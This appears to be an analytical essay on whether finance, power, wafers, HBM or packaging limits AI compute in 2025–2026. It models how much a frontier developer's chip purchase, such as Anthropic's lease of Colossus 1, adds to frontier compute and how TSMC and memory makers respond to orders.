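If finance were the limit, factories would have spare capacity, and cheaper loans would lead to more chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) tests this on one developer, Anthropic. In November 2025, Anthropic said it planned to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, although its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt that investors had provided for the project.

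About $34.5 billion of it pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the lenders with interest, and the lenders can claim the machines if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom, which helps make TPUs and so profits from the sale, has promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a limit.

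The remaining $4.5 billion has no such backing, and its lenders charge 8.5% interest. Lenders charge 5.75% on the largest backed part, which is $24 billion. The 2.75-percentage-point difference overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because the lenders of the backed debt also get their money back first.

The other $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with room for 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment. Their developers will lease them to Fluidstack, a data centre operator, which will supply Anthropic. For these sites, Google covers part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. Several developers are building at the same time, each with its own power connections and permits, because a site with power is much harder to find than empty land.

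Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Anthropic's borrowing is good evidence for this because investors arranged much of the debt before the company's revenue rose to more than $47 billion a year in May 2026. But Anthropic is only one company, and two large suppliers backed most of its borrowing. A developer without such partners might pay far more to borrow or be unable to borrow at all.

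Investors were also more nervous by October, when worries about funding and rising interest rates pushed down Asian chip shares. According to 박, TSMC said demand still exceeded supply after accounting for its customers' finances. As long as that remains true, easier credit mostly helps one buyer outbid another.

### How the limit moved from 2023 to 2026

The usual account is that packaging was the main limit in 2023, power in 2024 and 2025, and chip production in 2026. The spare 3-nanometre capacity in early 2025 fits this account only loosely, because Nvidia's main AI chips did not use that process. Packaging also stayed in short supply after 2023. In the third quarter of 2025, TSMC executives still described CoWoS packaging as very tight and sold out into 2026, according to IFP.

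The power shortage may have helped cause the chip shortage that followed. CNAS points out that a company that expects to run short of power orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand, so their factories are too small when the power arrives. Chipmakers' caution had a similar effect, as TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022.

Chip production probably still limits the world's total AI computing power in late 2026. Wafers, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging are all in short supply, while TSMC sees no general shortage of electricity. The evidence does not settle whether increasing the supply of wafers, HBM or packaging alone would yield more chips, and the answer may differ between chip designs.

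This uncertainty affects *a* because an AI company would take each input from different users. In 2025, AI chips used only a small part of advanced logic production but almost all CoWoS capacity and HBM. If logic wafers are the limit, an AI company can take them from phone makers, and the resulting chips are additional. If CoWoS is the limit, nearly all the capacity the company could take is already used for other AI chips, so *a* is close to zero until TSMC adds more. HBM lies between the two, since memory makers can convert standard production at a heavy cost.

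### One company's limit can differ from the world's

In late 2025, Microsoft still named energy as its main concern. In early 2026, OpenAI executives said their limit had shifted from power to chips. CNAS attributes such differences to each company's existing contracts and plans. Part of the difference may also be due to a change in the market between the two statements.

Suppose the world has 10 million chips and enough powered data centre space for 11 million. One company owns 1 million chips but has space for only 800,000, while the rest of the world has 9 million chips and space for 10.2 million. Power limits how many chips that company can run, even though chips are the limit for the world as a whole. If it leases its 200,000 spare chips to others, all 10 million can run.

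In practice, contracts, security requirements and the time it takes to move equipment can prevent such a deal. To judge a purchase, we therefore need to know both the world's limit, which determines whether the order leads to more production, and the buyer's own limit, which determines whether it can use what it buys.

### Signs of shortage and how they mislead

**Rental prices for old chips.** Computing power normally gets cheaper as better chips arrive, but in 2026 it became more expensive. Besides the rise in H100 rents that SemiAnalysis recorded, Dwarkesh Patel reports that short-term prices had risen more than 40% from their low point in February. IFP found that the median on-demand price of an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to $4.00 a year later.

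Yet sales of new H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, while Nvidia held hundreds of thousands of unsold H200s. Installed chips were scarce even though uninstalled ones were available. IFP attributes this to weak demand for new H200s at current prices, now that better chips are available. A power shortage would produce the same pattern, because buyers would save their limited space for the newest chips. High rents therefore show that running machines are scarce, but not whether the shortage is of chips or power.

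Rents can also rise while supply is growing quickly. Dwarkesh Patel argues that better AI models earn more money from the same computing power, so developers will pay more for it. Their demand creates a real shortage at the old price, but higher rents don't mean that factories have stopped expanding.

A **lead time** is the wait between order and delivery. Some of it is manufacturing, which takes months even without a queue. Customers can also lengthen the wait by ordering earlier in response to it. If a factory ships 1 million chips a month and has orders for 6 million, the wait is six months. If every customer then orders three months earlier to be safe, the factory has orders for 9 million and the wait grows to nine months, although nobody plans to use more chips.

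According to CNAS, customers have booked TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity through 2028. These bookings are strong evidence that a new customer will struggle to get wafers, but weaker evidence of how many chips the world will want in 2028, because customers may change their plans.

**Order backlogs.** In October 2025, Nvidia expected $500 billion of orders for its newest chips in 2025 and 2026. In March 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, forecast at least $1 trillion of sales through 2027. The second figure covers an extra year, so it does not mean that demand doubled in five months.

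Duplicate orders also inflate backlogs. If a developer looking for 100,000 chips asks three cloud companies for a quote, and each orders 100,000 in the hope of winning the contract, chipmakers receive orders for 300,000. Wei said on the July call that he believed every customer was telling him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore adjusts customers' requests downward and checks the progress of their data centres, including the buildings and racks.

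Nearly all the executives who describe the chip shortage benefit when people believe in it. Nvidia sells more if customers fear missing out, and cloud companies would rather tell investors that they lack chips than that they lack customers. In February 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said that OpenAI and Anthropic could quadruple their revenue with twice the computing power, a claim that also encourages companies to buy Nvidia's chips.

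Even TSMC describes its own limits differently depending on the occasion. In June, Wei said that chipmaking equipment was in short supply, according to Wang. In July, the company told investors that it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans. By December, Wei was blaming toolmakers in front of his customers. Executives are more believable when they admit something that reflects badly on their company, as when TSMC said that its packaging was holding customers back.

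Executives who name different bottlenecks don't always disagree. In February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the bottleneck was chips, and in March its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said it was memory. Both can be right, since a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is one cause of a shortage of AI chips.

### When chips wait for power

If electricity limits how many chips the world can run, making more chips does not by itself add to the computing power in use. Suppose the world has 10 million chips but enough electricity to run only 9 million. A buyer orders 100,000 more, and factories with spare capacity make them all. The whole order adds to the supply of chips, so the additional share is 1, but the number running is still 9 million. If the new chips are installed in a data centre and run, other chips must wait.

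The calculation should then track data centre capacity instead of chips. The variable *a* becomes the share of the buyer's power and space that would not otherwise have been available, and *f* becomes the share of the displaced capacity that other frontier developers would have used. A buyer that builds a new power plant for its chips adds computing power, while one that outbids a rival for an existing site mostly moves it.

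New chips can still add computing capacity when the electricity supply is fixed, because they often do more work per watt. If an operator replaces chips that supply 100,000 H100e with new ones that do twice as much work on the same electricity, the site supplies 200,000 H100e. Total capacity rises by only 100,000 H100e unless someone finds power for the old chips elsewhere.

The result is worse when chips are scarce worldwide and only the buyer lacks power. If the frontier developer from the earlier example orders 100,000 chips with *a* = 0.1 but can run only 60,000 of them, *b* falls from 1 to 0.6. Other users go without 90,000 chips that they had the power to run, so the world has 30,000 fewer chips in use. The buyer's other 40,000 chips sit idle until it has power for them. Frontier compute rises by 24,000 chips instead of 64,000 if *f* is 0.4, and falls by 21,000 if *f* is 0.9.

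Chips that sit idle for lack of electricity can add computing power once the buyer can run them, but their share of the world's stock shrinks while they wait. If the stock keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it will be about 1.8 times as large after six months, and those chips' share of it will have fallen by almost half. Idle chips can also reduce future supply, because a customer that can't use the chips it has is less likely to order more, and TSMC plans its factories around whether customers can use what it makes.

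## Working out who goes without the chips

When factories are full, a frontier developer that gets 100,000 new AI chips takes them, or the materials for them, from someone else. Suppose 20,000 of the chips use wafers and memory that would have gone into phones. Another 50,000 would have gone to advertising companies and small AI firms, and 30,000 to rival frontier developers. The purchase adds 20,000 AI chips to the world's supply, so *a* is 0.2. Rivals lose 30,000 of the 80,000 chips that other users would have had, so *f* is 30/80, or 0.375. Frontier compute grows by 70,000 chips, because the developer gains 100,000 and its rivals lose 30,000.

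Nobody publishes a list of who loses chips to a given order. We have to work out which users are at the margin, meaning those who would have had the chips if the order had not been placed.

### Phones, PCs and gaming hardware

AI chips made from wafers that a phone maker would otherwise have used count towards *a*, even if no new factory is built. SemiAnalysis forecasts that AI will take about 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, according to IFP. Most of these wafers become Nvidia's Rubin chips, Google's TPUv7 and Amazon's Trainium3.

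If TSMC made 100 of these wafers each year, AI companies would get 60 and then 86 in 2027, an increase of 43%. Other customers would go from 40 to 14. If TSMC instead raised its output by 20%, AI companies would get 103 wafers in 2027. Of their 43 extra wafers, 20 would come from the expansion and 23 from other customers. If output stayed at 100, getting the remaining 14 wafers after 2027 would give AI companies only 16% more.

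Some of this shift is not displacement, because a phone maker that moves its newest processor to TSMC's 2-nanometre process frees up 3-nanometre wafers even if no AI company outbids it for them.

Memory makers have shifted production too, with a larger effect on consumers. HBM needs more wafers per gigabyte than ordinary memory, so the silicon used for the HBM in a 192-gigabyte AI chip could have held roughly 580 to 770 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for about 50 to 60 phones with 12 gigabytes each. CNAS reports that some ordinary memory prices rose by more than 600% during 2025. Nvidia has also reportedly cancelled all new gaming graphics cards for 2026, for the first time in nearly 30 years.

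In May 2026, CNAS cited forecasts that memory shortages and higher prices would shrink the PC market by 11% that year and the smartphone market by 13%. According to IFP, the HBM factories that SK Hynix and Micron are building will not reach mass production until at least 2027, so the pressure on buyers may last.

Cheap phones rarely use 3-nanometre processors, so their buyers mainly give up memory. That memory allows more AI chips to be made only while high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is what limits production. If logic wafers are the limit, AI companies have to take them from makers of expensive phones, and TSMC protects some of those makers, such as Apple.

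### How much AI compute frontier developers use

Users of AI chips bear the rest of the loss, and *f* depends on how many of them are frontier developers. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30%. With Google's and Meta's frontier laboratories included, the total was probably under half.

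In September, Epoch AI published more detailed estimates for the same date. The table compares them with Epoch AI's rougher figures for the end of 2024. The last column assumes that 16 million H100e were in operation worldwide.

| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval for 2025 | Share of world total, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
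| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203,000 | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| All five | about 1.5 million | about 6.1 million | | 38% |

If chips take two quarters to install instead of one, the world total falls to 12 million H100e and the five developers' share rises to a little under half. The longer delay also lowers the estimates for Google and Meta, which limits the rise.

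The evidence is strongest for OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI added the same mix of Nvidia chips each year as Nvidia sold. It divided the added power by what each chip model's servers draw to estimate the number of chips, then converted that to H100e. As a check, it divided OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill by typical rental prices, which gave 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million from the power figures.

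For Anthropic, Epoch AI relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. OpenAI, as a rival, has reasons to misstate this, and the figure fits poorly with Anthropic's cloud bill, which was about 42% of OpenAI's.

The Google and Meta estimates involve more guesswork. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall. It assumes that Meta's frontier laboratory used about half of the company's chips and that the systems that recommend posts and advertisements used the rest. It bases this split partly on analysts' remarks on a podcast, and allows for the laboratory's share to be anywhere from a third to four fifths.

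There are other frontier developers besides these five. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and the best Chinese developers use some of it. Amazon and Microsoft also train their own large models.

### Why the average share is a poor guide to *f*

A new order affects only a few of the AI chips in operation, so *f* may differ from the five developers' share of all AI compute, which is 0.38.

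Suppose a cloud company receives 10,000 new chips this month and has promised all of them to frontier developers. If a buyer persuades it to hand over 1,000 of those chips, frontier developers lose all 1,000, so *f* is 1. If the company instead takes 1,000 chips from the pool it rents by the hour to start-ups, *f* is close to 0. Frontier developers use 38% of the world's chips, but that share doesn't affect *f* in either case.

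The developers' share of newly installed compute is still an average, but it is somewhat more relevant because new orders compete mostly with other new orders. The five developers' combined compute grew from about 1.5 million to 6.1 million H100e during 2025, while the world total roughly tripled to 16 million. They therefore took about 4.7 million of the 10.7 million H100e added worldwide, or 44%.

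If price decides who gets chips, the users who earn the least from them should be the first to go without. University researchers are an obvious example, and CNAS warns that rising costs may price them out. But they have few chips to give up. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress approved $30 million for the National AI Research Resource, which provides researchers with computing power. At the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour per H100, that would rent about 1,500 of them for a year.

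The largest non-frontier users can afford to keep their chips. Meta credits AI recommendations with much of a 5% rise in time spent on Facebook and a 30% rise in time spent on Instagram videos. Epoch AI thinks scaling up these systems could easily have added tens of billions of dollars to Meta's annual revenue, so a frontier developer would have to pay a great deal for the chips they run on. Long-term contracts also tie up much of the compute that frontier developers do not use.

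Frontier developers also compete with one another for large blocks of new chips. In Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026), Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis warned that Anthropic might have to settle for lower-quality compute because OpenAI was securing the best supply. *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026), from the market research company IDC, notes that Anthropic chose SpaceX over specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius because it needed a larger and more concentrated block of chips.

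*f* also varies between suppliers. Epoch AI calculates that if Amazon's Trainium2 chips made up half of Anthropic's fleet, Anthropic would have used about 58% of all Trainium2 capacity at the end of 2025. In that case, a new customer for Amazon's chips would be quite likely to displace Anthropic. A customer who rents old Nvidia GPUs by the hour would more often displace a small company.

For a large order of new chips in late 2026, a reasonable guess for *f* is between 0.4 and 0.8. The lower figure is close to frontier developers' share of new compute in 2025, and the higher one allows for their competing with each other for large blocks of chips. If *a* is 0.1, a frontier developer's purchase of 100,000 chips adds 64,000 chips to frontier compute when *f* is 0.4 and 28,000 when *f* is 0.8.

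### How long frontier developers can outgrow everyone else

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's grew about threefold. Epoch AI calculated what would happen if that continued and OpenAI and Anthropic started with a combined 20% of the world's AI compute. Their share would grow by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and passing 80% within five. The table sets the world's starting compute at 100 and also shows the compute left for everyone else.

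| Year | World | OpenAI and Anthropic | Everyone else | The two developers' share of the total | Their share of the compute added that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% | |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 220 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 580 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 1,420 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 2,980 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 3,820 | 84% | 95% |

Through year 5, the two developers can grow faster than the world total without other users losing chips in absolute terms. Other users only grow more slowly, with their total almost tripling in the first year but rising 28% in the fifth. In year 6, the two developers would need 81,920 units, more than the world's 72,900.

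The limit comes sooner if we count all five developers in the September estimates. They started 2026 with about 38% of the world's compute, after their total grew roughly fourfold in 2025. If they kept that pace while the world's compute tripled each year, they would take 57% of the compute added in 2026 and 77% in 2027. In 2028 they would need slightly more than all the compute added, so everyone else's compute would have to shrink.

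Some evidence suggests that the leaders are keeping up the pace. In testimony, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put its compute budget for 2026 at $50 billion, about three times what it spent in 2025, according to Epoch AI. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year. But two years of data are not enough to establish a trend. OpenAI also expects its data centres to expand slightly more slowly. It internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, and 12 gigawatts would mean growth of about 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold.

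The leaders could slow earlier than the table implies, because they cannot buy compute that other users have under contract and refuse to release. Faster growth in world supply would delay the limit, but would be expensive. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud and technology companies' capital spending will reach $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Once the leaders have absorbed all the compute they can from other users, sustaining fourfold growth would require total AI spending to more than double every year, even with better chips.

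As the leaders approach the limit, *f* should rise because the other users who remain will be few and hard to outbid, though it need not equal the leaders' share of the compute added each year. If *a* is 0.1 and *f* rises from 0.4 to 0.95, a frontier developer's purchase of 100,000 chips adds 14,500 chips to frontier compute instead of 64,000. The same purchase by a company that does no frontier work would remove 85,500 chips from the frontier instead of 36,000.

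Phone makers' wafers may run short over the same years, which would lower *a* as well. If *a* falls from 0.3 to 0.1 while *f* rises from 0.4 to 0.9, the gain from the frontier developer's purchase drops from 72,000 chips to 19,000. So unless new factories open in time, a frontier purchase in 2026 could add several times as much to frontier compute as the same purchase in 2028.

### Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1

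The clearest transfer between frontier developers so far is Anthropic's lease of the Colossus 1 data centre in May 2026. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX and renamed SpaceXAI, built it for its chatbot, Grok. The site has about 230,000 Nvidia GPUs, equivalent to roughly 280,000 H100s, or nearly a quarter of the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

Anthropic used the capacity to serve customers. On the day it announced the deal, it doubled the five-hour usage limits for its coding tool, Claude Code, on paid plans and stopped lowering those limits at peak hours for individual subscribers.

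Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month under contracts that run until May 2029, according to SpaceX's stock-market filing, which Willison (2026) quotes. Either company can end them with 90 days' notice. The contracts also cover part of Colossus 2, a newer site nearby, and Fortune (2026) puts the total at roughly 325,000 GPUs. If the roughly 95,000 GPUs outside Colossus 1 are Blackwells like the others at Colossus 2, they supply about 240,000 H100e, almost as much as Colossus 1.

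**What xAI would have done with the chips.** The lease of Colossus 1 led to no new production, so *a* is 0. Anthropic uses all the chips for frontier work, so *b* is 1. The change in frontier compute depends only on *f*, here the fraction of the capacity that xAI would have used. If xAI would have used all of it, the lease adds nothing. If half would have sat idle, the lease adds 140,000 H100e to the frontier compute in use. Epoch AI's estimates would not show that gain, because they count the chips available to each developer, whether or not they are in use.

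xAI was struggling to use the site. It had planned to train its best models on three data centres working together, but delays in the connections between them got in the way, as Ludlow (2026), in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It*, reported. The other two sites were more than 10 miles away, and Colossus 1 had ageing network equipment and a mixture of Nvidia chip generations, according to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*.

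Mixed chips are a particular problem for training because all the chips work on one calculation, so the fast ones have to wait for the slow ones. The work of answering users can be split into many separate jobs, so an older chip can run at its own pace. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used* says this mixture is why Anthropic uses Colossus 1 to run models. Musk said he was willing to lease it because SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*.

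Advisor Perspectives' *Forget Grok. Musk's AI Edge Is Infrastructure, Not Software* (2026) claims that Grok was using only 11% of the site's computing power. This is weak evidence that the other 89% of the chips were idle, because the 11% may be the share of the chips' theoretical top speed that xAI achieved, and even busy chips fall well short of that speed. If 89% of the chips were idle, the lease would have added about 250,000 H100e to the frontier compute in use.

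Other evidence also suggests that SpaceX did not have chips to spare. SpaceX warned investors in its filing that it needed far more AI chips than it could get, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. Even a site poorly suited to training could have run Grok for users or handled smaller experiments. The Blackwells at Colossus 2 were better suited to training, so xAI probably gave up more computing power it could have used by leasing them out.

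SpaceX could also have found another tenant. It signed its rental contract with Google only a few weeks after the Anthropic deal. Large blocks of chips were scarce, so it seems more likely that Google or another frontier developer would have rented Colossus 1 than that it would have sat idle for long. In that case, even if xAI would not have used the chips itself, Anthropic's lease mainly determined which developer got them, and it added little to frontier compute beyond putting the chips to full use sooner.

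Once a company can rent out its chips, using them itself means giving up the rent. By November, Musk was warning that renting out computing power might be more profitable for SpaceX than developing new AI (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). If SpaceX rents out more of its chips for that reason, other developers could gain compute that SpaceXAI loses, without any new chips being made.

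If SpaceX used Anthropic's rent to expand, the lease would have added to supply indirectly. SpaceX's capital spending was $10.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, including $7.72 billion for AI (Futurum Group, *SpaceX S-1*). By the third quarter it had risen to $19.6 billion (Gerut 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Three months of Anthropic's rent is $3.75 billion, about 40% of the increase.

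That does not show the rent caused the increase. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, and analysts expect its debt to grow from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029, so it had other ways to pay for chips. It was also expanding before it received the rent. Epoch AI estimates that the two Colossus sites grew from about 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025 to 1.4 million by mid-2026. Without Colossus 1, SpaceXAI may still have had up to 1.1 million H100e of that, more than before the lease.

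The Google contract is more clearly linked to building new computing capacity. Cape Fear Advisors points out that it let Google leave or take fewer chips if SpaceX missed a September delivery date, a provision that makes sense for hardware SpaceX had not yet installed. A contract like this gives SpaceX a reason to order more chips and the money to pay for them.

But more orders do not guarantee more production. Suppose SpaceX spent a year of Anthropic's rent, $15 billion, on new AI systems. At roughly the price in Anthropic's TPU financing, about $34.5 billion per gigawatt, that would buy some 430,000 H100e. With *a* at 0.1, the order would increase production by only 43,000 H100e. The other 387,000 would otherwise have gone to other buyers, possibly including Anthropic.

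## Estimating how much new capacity a purchase brings about

In the example of SpaceX spending Anthropic's rent on new systems, *a* was 0.1. That is plausible for chips due within a year, but it may be much too low for chips due in five years, because manufacturers can build factories in that time. To estimate *a* over longer periods, we need to know how orders lead manufacturers to build factories, and whether they would have built them anyway.

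### From an order to a factory

A frontier developer usually tells a cloud company how much computing power it wants. The cloud company orders from a chip designer, which sends forecasts to the chip manufacturer TSMC and the memory makers. A forecast does not oblige anyone to pay, but some customers commit themselves by placing orders they cannot cancel, paying deposits, or promising to buy a minimum quantity for several years.

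The manufacturer then decides whether to invest. TSMC's board approves the money, TSMC orders equipment, and the capacity opens one to two years later (謝, 2026, *台積電 2027 年資本支出可能上看 850 億美元，美銀維持買進、目標價 3,100 元*). That schedule probably requires a building ready for the machines, because Wei said in January 2026 that a new factory takes two to three years.

The table applies these times to an order placed in December 2026. The last column adds the four to ten months between a finished die and a working chip in a data centre.

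| Manufacturer's response | First extra wafers | First extra chips at work |
|---|---|---|
| Runs existing machines harder or converts them | First half of 2027 | Mid-2027 to spring 2028 |
| Installs machines in an existing building | End of 2027 to end of 2028 | Spring 2028 to autumn 2029 |
| Builds a new factory | End of 2028 to end of 2029 | Spring 2029 to autumn 2030 |

### When one buyer can tip the decision

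A factory is too large to build for one ordinary order, so most orders add no capacity, but a few cause TSMC to build another factory. Suppose TSMC builds one for every 1 million chips a year of additional demand it believes is real, and a buyer doesn't know how close TSMC is to building the next. An order for 100,000 chips a year then has a one-in-ten chance of causing TSMC to build a factory that makes 1 million chips a year. The average increase in output is 100,000 chips a year, the same as the order, so *a* is 1. If TSMC believes only half of the demand its customers report, the chance falls to one in twenty and *a* falls to 0.5.

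Requests also tend to shrink as they pass from company to company. In a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel says that OpenAI and Anthropic know how much they need, Nvidia plans for slightly less, and some suppliers plan for half. If a cloud company, a chip designer, TSMC and a toolmaker each acted on 80% of the request they received, the toolmaker would plan for 41% of what the developer wanted.

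He also describes an order that did reach the factory. In the third quarter of 2025, Google raised its planned TPU production several times within six weeks, largely to supply Anthropic, and had to explain the increase to TSMC. When Google later asked for more, TSMC offered perhaps 5 to 10% extra for 2026 and suggested planning for 2027. By this account, which Patel pieced together from supply-chain data, one developer's order changed how TSMC used its factories, though this does not show that TSMC built more of them.

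A firm order can lead to a new factory only if TSMC is holding back because it doubts demand. If TSMC is already building as fast as it can find workers and machines, even a prepaid order just lengthens the queue. During 2026, the main limit on TSMC's expansion seems to have shifted from doubt about demand to how fast it can build. In January, Wei said he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real and had spent months questioning his customers and their customers. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026) reports that by September TSMC was building nearly 20 factories at once, four to five times its usual number, and that a lack of workers and tools was holding it back. A firm order in 2023 would probably have raised TSMC's investment more than one does now.

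### Why manufacturers held back

TSMC's capital spending fell in both 2023 and 2024, although ChatGPT had set off an AI boom at the end of 2022. It rose 37% to $41 billion in 2025, and in January 2026 TSMC planned to spend $52–56 billion that year. Wei said the contribution of this spending to supply would be "almost none" in 2026 and small in 2027, with a significant increase only in 2028 and 2029. The technology analyst Ben Thompson sets out this history in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* and blames the current shortage on the low investment of 2023 and 2024.

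Nearly all the costs of a chip factory are fixed, so a half-empty one can lose money quickly. Suppose a factory's buildings and machines cost $4 billion a year in depreciation, and its materials cost $1 billion when it is full. If it sells $8 billion of wafers at full capacity, it earns $3 billion. At half capacity it sells $4 billion of wafers and saves only $0.5 billion on materials, so it loses $0.5 billion.

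Chipmakers have also learned to distrust orders. Early in the pandemic, carmakers cancelled their chip orders, then could not get chips when sales recovered. CNAS reports that this cost the car industry an estimated $210 billion in 2021. Buyers placed duplicate orders during the shortage, which led chipmakers to build too much.

Memory makers have been through more of these cycles. The industry had over 20 significant producers in the 1990s and has three main ones today. Typically, makers race to expand when demand rises, and two or three years later a glut drives prices down. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법* that this happened after the 2018 boom and again in 2023.

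The last glut delayed memory makers' response to AI, because they lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories. Dylan Patel says it was already clear in 2024 that AI models that reason at length would need far more memory. Prices took about a year to reflect this, and makers took another three to six months to start building. He expects no meaningful new factories before late 2027 or 2028. The delay between the need becoming clear and new factories opening is therefore three to four years, and construction accounts for only about two of them.

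### Signs that supply is responding

TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs in $100 billion* (2026) reports that in July 2026 TSMC raised its spending plan for the year to as much as $64 billion and announced a $100 billion expansion in Arizona. The new range is $60–64 billion, and its midpoint is about 50% above TSMC's 2025 spending. By July, TSMC's forecast of the equipment it would need for 2026 was 1.9 times the forecast from the end of 2025, according to AsiaAI.FYI.

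In October, TSMC raised its sales forecast but left its spending plan unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). A lack of money was probably not the reason. TSMC held about $126 billion in cash and securities, and its finance chief said the same day that equipment was in short supply, according to the transcript 张 published in *台积电法说会*.

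The increase comes in later years instead. TSMC's board approved 116% more capital spending in 2026 than in 2025, and Bank of America expects the company to spend $80–90 billion in 2027, according to 钛媒体's *美银：预计台积电2027年资本开支或达900亿美元，先进制程扩产加速*. Some of the spending will also yield wafers sooner. 謝 reports that buildings and clean rooms accounted for 35% of the budget over the past year, down from an average of 47% in 2024 and 2025, which suggests that TSMC is moving from building factories to equipping them.

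TSMC has also changed its plans for individual factories. It normally stops expanding a process once capacity reaches its target, but it was already planning three new factories for its 3-nanometre process, in Tainan, Arizona and Japan. In October it added another in Tainan, with production due in the first half of 2028. That is only 15 to 20 months after the announcement, so TSMC may have had part of the site ready. It also expects the Arizona factory to start production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned.

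A buyer can also try to create capacity itself. Elon Musk wants to build his own chip factories in a project called Terafab, and in October TSMC was discussing whether it could use the factories' capacity, on condition that TSMC ran them. Dylan Patel thinks Musk could probably build a clean room in a year or two but could not quickly develop the manufacturing process. TSMC already has a process, so a joint project could produce chips much sooner than Musk could alone.

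Memory makers are also expanding. In August, SK Hynix committed $38.1 billion to new plants in Yongin and Cheongju (Lilly, 2026, *SK Hynix Bets $38B On New Fabs To Lock In AI Memory*). Micron bought an existing factory from a Taiwanese maker of older chips, which is quicker than building one.

### Capacity that arrives early

Opening the Arizona factory early adds less than building an extra one. Suppose a factory makes 400,000 AI chips a year. If an order leads the manufacturer to open it three months early, the world gains 100,000 chips. After that, the factory makes only what it would have made anyway, and the 100,000 chips become a shrinking share of a growing stock. A factory that nobody would otherwise have built adds 400,000 chips every year, or 1.2 million after three years.

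These cases are hard to tell apart when a company announces a factory. If TSMC would have built the extra Tainan factory two years later anyway, building it now adds only two years of output. A later glut can also cancel part of the gain. If factories built in response to today's orders leave too much capacity in 2029, manufacturers will build less afterward, as memory makers did after 2023. An order's effect on output can therefore be larger after three years than after six.

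### Prepaid contracts and places in the queue

Micron's old "long-term" memory contracts lasted 12 months and were in effect handshakes, says its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra. Most of the new ones run until the end of 2030. Customers must pay for the agreed quantity even if they do not take it, and they have no exit clause. Most contracts also set a minimum price, which Mehrotra says would give Micron a higher gross margin than at any past peak (박, 2026, *마이크론 회장이 밝힌 '메모리 장기공급계약'의 비밀*).

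By the end of July, Micron had signed 16 such contracts, 14 of them worth at least about $100 billion in total. Customers had provided $22 billion in advance payments and other financial commitments, including $18 billion in cash. Samsung's total advances from customers rose 70% in the first half of 2026 (Wang, 2026, *Samsung advances jump 70% amid shift to long-term memory deals*).

These contracts address manufacturers' fear of building for customers who then disappear, so they should make manufacturers more willing to expand. But a contract can also merely reserve memory that existing factories would have made anyway. Samsung and SK Hynix have each reserved about 70% of their capacity for long-term agreements, and Micron about 60%, according to *Memory LTAs lock up 50-70% of capacity* (Han, 2026). Suppose a maker produces 100 units and has promised 70 of them. If a new customer signs up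 for 10 more and the maker builds nothing, everyone else has 20 units to share instead of 30, and *a* is zero. If the maker builds capacity for 10 more because of the contract, *a* is 1.

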